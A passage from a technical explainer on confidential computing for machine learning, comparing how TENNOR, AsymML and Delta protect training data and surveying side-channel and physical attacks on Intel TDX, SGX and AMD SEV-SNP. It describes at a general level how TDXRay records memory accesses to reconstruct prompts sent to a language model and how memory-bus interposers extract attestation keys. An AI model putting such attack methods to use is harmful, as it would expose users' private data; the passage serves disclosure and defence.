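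TENNOR hides the selection by following the same sequence of memory accesses for every batch. It makes a fixed number of requests per record, then scans the entire table of neurons and copies the requested ones into place. It also pads each group of neurons to the same size and sorts using a fixed order of comparisons. The number and positions of the nonzero input features remain public. If the features represent words in a text, their positions could reveal which words it contains. Qu and colleagues describe a way to hide the number and positions too, and estimate that it would add at most 0.07% to the running time.

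The table gives the time for one batch of 32 records. The baseline hides accesses with Path ORAM, a general method that shuffles data as the program reads it. TENNOR used 44 threads in an Intel TDX virtual machine, while the baseline could use only one.

| Dataset | Output neurons | Path ORAM | TENNOR | One pass over the data with TENNOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki10-31K | About 31,000 | 2.6 hours | 4.1 minutes | 30.5 hours |
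| Amazon subset | About 93,000 | 16 hours | 11.6 minutes | 256.5 hours |
| Wiki-325K | About 325,000 | 208 hours | 26.3 minutes | 24,364 hours |

Qu and colleagues extrapolated the last column from 40 batches. At this speed, a single pass over the largest dataset would take almost three years, so TENNOR is practical only for the smaller tasks.

AsymML and Delta use ordinary convolutions, which read all their weights in the same order for every image, so they don't need TENNOR's high-overhead method of hiding which neurons they use. Their enclave code would still need versions of ReLU, max pooling and softmax whose memory accesses don't depend on the data.

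### Attacks on current processors

Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) showed that an attacker can observe such patterns in virtual machines protected by Intel TDX. Their tool, TDXRay, runs on the host and records which 64-byte pieces of memory a protected machine uses. It requires control of the host's kernel or hypervisor (the software that manages virtual machines), but not physical access or cooperation from the protected machine. It worked on all three generations of Intel server processors they tested.

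Researchers have reconstructed prompts that users sent to a language model. Before the model runs, a program on the CPU looks up each piece of text in a table, and the sequence of lookups reveals the text. A GPU with its own enclave does not prevent this leak because the leak happens before the data reaches the GPU.

Intel's threat model excludes side channels of this kind, and Hornetz and colleagues say their result demonstrates a known limitation. In November 2025, they informed Intel and several companies that rely on confidential computing, including Apple, Google and Anthropic. As a software fix, they built a lookup table whose access pattern doesn't depend on the text. They also propose monitoring for signs of an attack and changing the processor's cache.

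Other attacks require physical access to the server. In autumn 2025, academic teams disclosed three, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, which use a device placed between the processor and its memory. The first two worked on DDR4 memory, and TEE.fail extended the approach to the newer DDR5. Together, they affected Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. Intel and AMD responded that such physical attacks are outside their threat models.

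WireTap and TEE.fail also extracted keys used for attestation. An attacker with such a key can make ordinary software look like a genuine enclave, so a hospital that relies on attestation might send its data to the attacker.

A cloud operator may have both kinds of access, while an outside intruder with administrative rights usually controls only the software. TDXRay works on TDX and would not run unchanged against the SGX enclaves that AsymML and Delta use, but software attacks on SGX's memory accesses are much older than TDXRay.

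### Which protections survive

| Failure | AsymML | Delta |
|---|---|---|
| The GPU returns false results | First-layer residuals are unaffected; later ones may reveal much more | Stored residuals are unaffected; the attacker can steer the main model |
| The host observes memory accesses | The noise still covers the residuals, but not what the accesses reveal | The same |
| The attacker reads the enclave's memory | Pictures, low-rank parts and logits are exposed | Pictures, backbone and main model are exposed |
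| The attacker forges attestation | The data owner may hand over everything | The same |

The noise in both systems protects only what the enclave sends out. An attacker who reads the enclave's memory can copy the original picture before the enclave decomposes it. Even the low-rank part alone would reveal nearly everything except fine detail. In the two-channel example, it differs from the full input by only 2.4% of the norm.

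A leak may also be partial or temporary. If the attacker reads the enclave for only an hour and doesn't obtain the decryption key, records the enclave handled at other times keep whatever protection the noise gave them. With the key, the attacker could decrypt the whole dataset.

The enclave's random numbers are another valuable target. An attacker who learns the noise that AsymML added could subtract it from every stored residual and recover the exact values. Delta's attacker has only one bit per entry, so knowing the noise reveals only whether the original entry was above or below a known number.

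For most entries, that number is too large to be informative. An ImageNet residual has about 200,000 entries and a norm of at most C. If the entries are about equal in magnitude, each is at most about C/450, while Delta's printed formula gives noise with a standard deviation of 1.42C. Only about one bit in 800 would reveal anything about its entry. Delta's differential privacy guarantee would no longer hold, but the attacker would still be far from recovering the residual.
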